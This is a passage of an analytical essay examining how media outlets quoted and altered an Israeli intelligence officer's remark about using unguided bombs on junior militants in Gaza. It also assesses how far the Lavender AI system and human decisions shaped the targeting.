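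But unguided bombs could have fallen mostly on junior militants without any such rule. There were far more junior militants than senior ones, and many lived in small buildings. If pilots used whatever bombs were available and reserved precision weapons for towers and sensitive sites, the result would look much like what C. described. An intelligence officer who saw that pattern might reasonably have explained it by the targets' importance. C.'s account is still plausible, but so far only Abraham's sources support it.

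### What AI contributed

None of this evidence suggests that software picked the bombs. Sylvia wrote in the later RUSI commentary that it is unknown whether the IDF used machine learning when planning strikes, the stage at which someone chooses a weapon. The dispute about AI is therefore about whether automation produced so many targets that the IDF had to economise on bombs.

Sebastian Ben Daniel argued in April 2026 that algorithms made mass strikes on junior militants possible and left the supply of munitions as the only limit. Two years earlier, Joyner had called AI "a distraction" in Outside the Beltway. He wrote that people, presumably very senior ones, had decided to bomb militants at home and accept high civilian losses. He believed the IDF would have made the same calculation if junior staff had found the targets by hand.

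The dates support Joyner's account of who set the rules. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, hours after the Hamas attack began, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. That was about two weeks before the IDF gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists. The order also supports Abraham's statement that The New York Times had confirmed the limit of 20, although it applied to strikes in general, not only those on junior militants. On 8 October the leadership capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, enough for 25 strikes at 20 civilians each. It removed the cap two days later.

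Joyner's view that the IDF would have done the same without AI is less convincing. In earlier wars, staff working by hand had listed only a few dozen men. In this war, 11 officers and officials told Kingsley's team, the air force went through much of its bank of vetted targets within days. Five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of new targets each day. There were too many intercepted calls for people to track, so one common solution was software that flagged calls when a phone's location roughly matched its owner's home address. Arabic speakers could then listen to those calls. Without such tools, senior officers could still have ordered strikes on tens of thousands of low-ranking men, but their staff could hardly have found so many of them at home in a few weeks.

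Ben Daniel goes too far, though, in treating munitions as the only limit. Israel's use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023 to under 2,500 a month from February to May 2024, partly because it began to conserve ammunition, as he would expect. But the leadership also tightened the rules. By late January, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes that endangered more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 or fewer. The software could presumably still produce names then, but the IDF chose to bomb fewer of the people it named.

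More recent work mostly takes a position between the two men. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*, which draws on Israeli military data from May 2025, concludes that AI sped up targeting but was not the sole cause of the civilian deaths, and that weapons and the thresholds for collateral damage also mattered. According to those data, 83 percent of the Palestinians Israeli forces had killed in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers the whole war and every kind of attack, so it doesn't show the separate effect of AI or of unguided bombs. In the later RUSI commentary, Sylvia says the IDF used AI to "expand and expedite" its targeting rather than refine it, but blames the failures "solely on human choices".

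It is also unclear how much of the automation Lavender did. Sixteen soldiers and officials told Kingsley's team about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. This account is closer to the IDF's description than to Abraham's. But three officers said that in some units, being listed in Lavender was enough to confirm a man as a militant, while officers elsewhere insisted on hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's armed wing. The IDF replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

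Even the IDF's leaders may not know how many strikes depended on AI. A former senior military official said the intelligence reports they received did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system, the NZ Herald reported.

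## How the quote spread and what was changed

C.'s sentence appeared with identical wording in two articles on 3 April 2024. +972 attributes it to C., while The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) attributes it only to "one intelligence officer". Over the next ten days, other outlets copied the sentence, paraphrased it or reported on Lavender without it. Those that copied it kept the wording, but several writers changed the explanation around it.

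### The first ten days

On 5 April Bella Caledonia, a Scottish political website, quoted the passage from +972 Magazine under the heading "Unimportant People" and kept the attribution to C. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, published a week after the original report, and O'Connell's (2024) *The machine does it coldly*, an Irish Times column of 13 April, both quote the full sentence. Green Social Thought, a website on green politics, reposted Abraham's text word for word.

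Other writers paraphrased the quote. Meyer (2024) summarised the practice in Fortune's technology newsletter on 4 April, in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*. John covered it for CNN the same week in *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's opinion column *'Where's Daddy?'* gave its own version on 7 April. The Independent's *Israel reportedly used 'Lavender' AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets* left out the unguided bombs.

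| Article | Date (2024) | C.'s sentence | Reason for the unguided bombs | How often the IDF used them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine | 3 April | Yes, from C. | Cost and shortage | "preferred to only", "only", "usually" |
| The Guardian | 3 April | Yes, from "one intelligence officer" | Cost and shortage | "typically", "usually" |
| Meyer | 4 April | No | Low value of the targets | "routinely" |
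| John | Same week | No | None | "preferred" |
| The Independent | Same week | No | Bombs not mentioned | Bombs not mentioned |
| Bella Caledonia | 5 April | Yes, from C. | Cost and shortage | "preferred to only" |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | 7 April | No | Saving expensive bombs for senior figures | No qualifier |
| Truthdig | Following week | Yes, from "an intelligence officer" | Cost and shortage, with the stress on cost | No qualifier |
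| O'Connell | 13 April | Yes, from "one intelligence source" | Cost and shortage | No qualifier |

The Philadelphia Inquirer mentioned the cost of the bombs but left out the shortage, so its readers got only the reason that is harder to defend. Meyer left out both and attributed the use of dumb bombs to "the low value of the targets". That wording is fair, since C. did call the targets unimportant, but without the shortage the choice of bombs reads as contempt rather than rationing.

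The Philadelphia Inquirer also added a detail, saying in a column that the army used dumb bombs on low-level suspects to save smart bombs "for their higher-ups". Abraham's sources said that the army wanted to save its more expensive weapons, but none of them said it was saving them for senior commanders. The one officer who named a purpose, E., talked about a possible war with Hezbollah. The columnist's inference is natural and may be right, but the claim that the army allocated bombs by rank has the least evidence of any part of the story.

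Truthdig printed both reasons but commented on only one, calling "cost accounting" a key factor. It also mentioned an officer who had authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, "presumably with the added benefit of the cost-savings", though the officer had said nothing about savings.

Truthdig, O'Connell and the Guardian all left out the letter C., so their readers couldn't connect the sentence with C.'s other statement, that officers "usually" used dumb bombs. +972 had mistakenly called the weapons "unguided missiles"; a bomb has no engine, so it isn't a missile. The Guardian wrote "unguided munitions". John, Truthdig and O'Connell all repeated "missiles", which suggests that they took this part from +972.

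### Abraham's interviews

In several interviews that week, Abraham emphasized the role of the software. He told Democracy Now! on 5 April that "AI-based warfare allows people to escape accountability". In CBC Radio's *Israel accused of using AI to choose Gaza targets* (2024), broadcast on 8 April, he described a "policy of using unguided munitions to bomb private houses". He called this bombing a consequence of Lavender, Where's Daddy? and "the way that these systems were used".

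This explanation differs from C.'s. Lavender and Where's Daddy? can explain why the IDF bombed so many houses, but not why it used unguided bombs on them, which C. had attributed to price and supply. Abraham's last phrase allows for the officers' own decisions, but a listener who hadn't read the article could easily have missed it.

A copy of the CBC interview also contains an error. Abraham described killing a man at home with a bomb weighing 2,000 pounds, but a transcript that a blog reposted in April 2026 has "a bomb that weighs £2,000", which turns the weight into a price. This is obviously a slip, but it understates the price in a story about expensive bombs, since even an unguided bomb of that size costs several times as much.

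Abraham also spoke to Channel 4 News in Britain. Summarizing that interview, The New Arab's *Israel use of artificial intelligence to target Gazans is driven by revenge* (2024) reports that a soldier takes under 20 seconds to decide whether to target a home full of people. According to +972, B. spent the 20 seconds checking that the target was a man, and permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of the civilian deaths. Bella Caledonia, writing about the same interview, called Abraham "the whistle-blower", but he was the reporter and the officers were his sources.

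### Reactions from governments and in Israel

Within days, White House national security spokesman John Kirby told CNN that the United States was looking into the report and had not verified it, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. In that story Kirby doesn't address the choice of bombs.

An international law expert at the US State Department told The Guardian they had "never remotely heard of a one to 15 ratio being deemed acceptable". The expert spoke anonymously, so this was not an American government position. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the paper that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in some strikes, but that an army can't set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. Both were discussing the limit on civilian deaths. On the choice of bombs, conflict experts told the paper that if Israel had used dumb bombs to flatten thousands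 of homes, this could help explain the death toll.

In +972 Magazine's December 2025 interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham recalled that the article caused shock abroad and that both the United Nations and the White House spoke about it. He said fewer outlets picked it up in Israel, where much of the coverage was favourable and presented Lavender as proof of how advanced the army was. He added that Israeli media often treat publication in the Guardian as the news itself. The army's spokesman also seems to have paid attention to the Guardian, since UPI described his 7 April defence of Lavender as a response to that paper's report.

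### B.'s remark about police and civil defence workers

B.'s remark that it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on police and civil defence workers is easy to confuse with C.'s. B. made it while explaining in +972 Magazine that the number of people on Lavender's list kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

The officers had a motive for setting the threshold low. B. said that commanders shouted at them for more targets, and that on a day without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. doesn't say whether the IDF bombed any of the police or civil defence workers who then appeared among the targets. The remark suggests that B. thought it shouldn't bomb them, but the lower threshold suggests that it sometimes did.

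The threshold was one cause, and the training data was another. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. This bothered him because a system trained on their communications is more likely to pick out civilians who communicate in similar ways.

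The Guardian prints both remarks without identifying either speaker by letter, so a reader could easily attribute them to the same officer. That reader would think police and rescue workers were the "unimportant people" who got the cheap bombs, although B. thought they weren't worth a bomb at all.

A third remark in the +972 article is closer to C.'s. An unnamed source was surprised by orders to destroy a home to kill one foot soldier who hardly mattered to the fighting, and nicknamed such men "garbage targets". The same source considered these strikes more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises simply for deterrence. The remark supports reading "unimportant" as a judgement of a man's military value. Unless C. was also this source, it also shows that C. wasn't alone in talking about the targets with contempt.

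### Decisions that moved from officers to software

Some outlets attributed decisions to the software that the officers had attributed to the army. The clearest example is Dawn's headline of 4 April 2024, *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative*. +972 reported that the army set that limit. The New Arab made a similar change when it reported that, according to a source, revenge largely motivated the use of AI to select targets. In +972, the officer D. saw "an element of revenge" in the army's permissive policy on civilian deaths, and A. used the word "revenge" to describe the general atmosphere.

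Truthdig called AI "the decider of who lives and who dies". Bella Caledonia quoted a commentator, Haroon Rafique, who said Lavender uses drones with facial recognition to follow people home and then "orchestrates" the bombing of their houses. The Philadelphia Inquirer said Lavender tracked people to their homes, but Where's Daddy? and similar programs did that. None of these writers said the software chose the bombs, but a reader who believes Lavender organised the whole strike would probably assume it did.

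O'Connell was more careful about the machine's role, writing that the men and women of the IDF, not an AI system, had set the limits on civilian deaths. He also correctly introduced C.'s sentence as a comment on attacks against low-ranking targets. But in the next paragraph, O'Connell wrote that "the language of Israeli officials" mirrored the way the IDF's AI systems "calculate the value of Palestinian lives".

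Both phrases go beyond the quotation. Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants, not the value of their lives, and C. had called suspected militants unimportant, not Palestinians in general. "Israeli officials" also makes one anonymous officer sound like a state spokesman, when the actual spokesmen denied much of what the officers said. C. didn't say that bringing whole houses down on families puts a low value on everyone inside, though O'Connell could reasonably argue that it does.

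Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, tried to clear up what it called "a haze of techno-confusion" about Lavender. It explained that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people still choose a target from the list and oversee the attack with conventional weapons. It compared Lavender's work to that of an intelligence officer, not a weapon's guidance system. This matches the officers' account, although the 20-second checks some of them made hardly amount to choosing a target.

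### Doubts about whether anyone can check it

Journalists' and analysts' doubts were mostly about verification. Meyer pointed out that +972 named none of its sources and that Fortune could not verify their accounts. Sylvia wrote in the later RUSI commentary that nobody can fully judge whether the reported claims are true unless the IDF gives full access to its systems.

Even access to Lavender might not be enough to verify C.'s remark, because it would not show which bomb the air force dropped on whom. None of these writers argued that Abraham had misquoted C. or taken the sentence out of context, and they would have had no way to find out.

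Abraham told CBC Radio that after the IDF denied using AI to identify militants, he went back to some of his sources and read them the statement. He said they were surprised, because whole teams in the military were working on automating the production of targets. This further check makes an honest misunderstanding about the software less likely, but it provides no more evidence about the bombs, because the statement he described reading out was about AI.

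### Later uses

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, includes both the +972 Magazine and Guardian articles in one entry on Lavender and the Gospel. Researchers who start there will find the sentence twice, attributed once to C. and once to "one intelligence officer", and might think two people said it. In Chile, the journal *Cuadernos de Beauchef* published a Spanish version of the +972 article with Abraham's permission.

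In later debates on military AI, writers have used the Lavender report mainly as evidence about surveillance and human control. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (September 2024) assessed four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza, none of which chooses bombs. One tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuations, and another, Lavender, rates people's suspected links to armed groups. In July 2025, Chris Daniels, an AI specialist, stressed to The National the volume of images, phone records, messages and social media that years of surveillance had supplied. Tal Hagin, an Israeli analyst, told the paper that AI may soon make most battlefield decisions, if it doesn't already.

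Abraham's emphasis had shifted by then, or at least narrowed. In the +972 Magazine interview of December 2025, he named three things that explained the air campaign: the number of civilians the army was willing to kill, its habit of attacking men at home, and its use of AI to generate targets. He did not mention the choice of bomb among them. One of his sources had told him that the logic was quantity over quality. If the army suspected 40,000 men, it could aim for 40,000 houses, because each man had one.

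The report came up again in 2026, during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a magazine for American diplomats, discussed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the military use of its models. A contributor warned that AI can serve as a "permission structure" for killing, making it hard to hold anyone responsible, and cited Lavender to show that the danger is "real and realized". The contributor quoted +972's passage about AI taking over most of the work of identifying militants, which includes the IDF's denial that it had a kill list. C.'s remark would have been a weaker example, because C. was describing a decision made by officers and explained it by the price and supply of bombs, without mentioning a machine.
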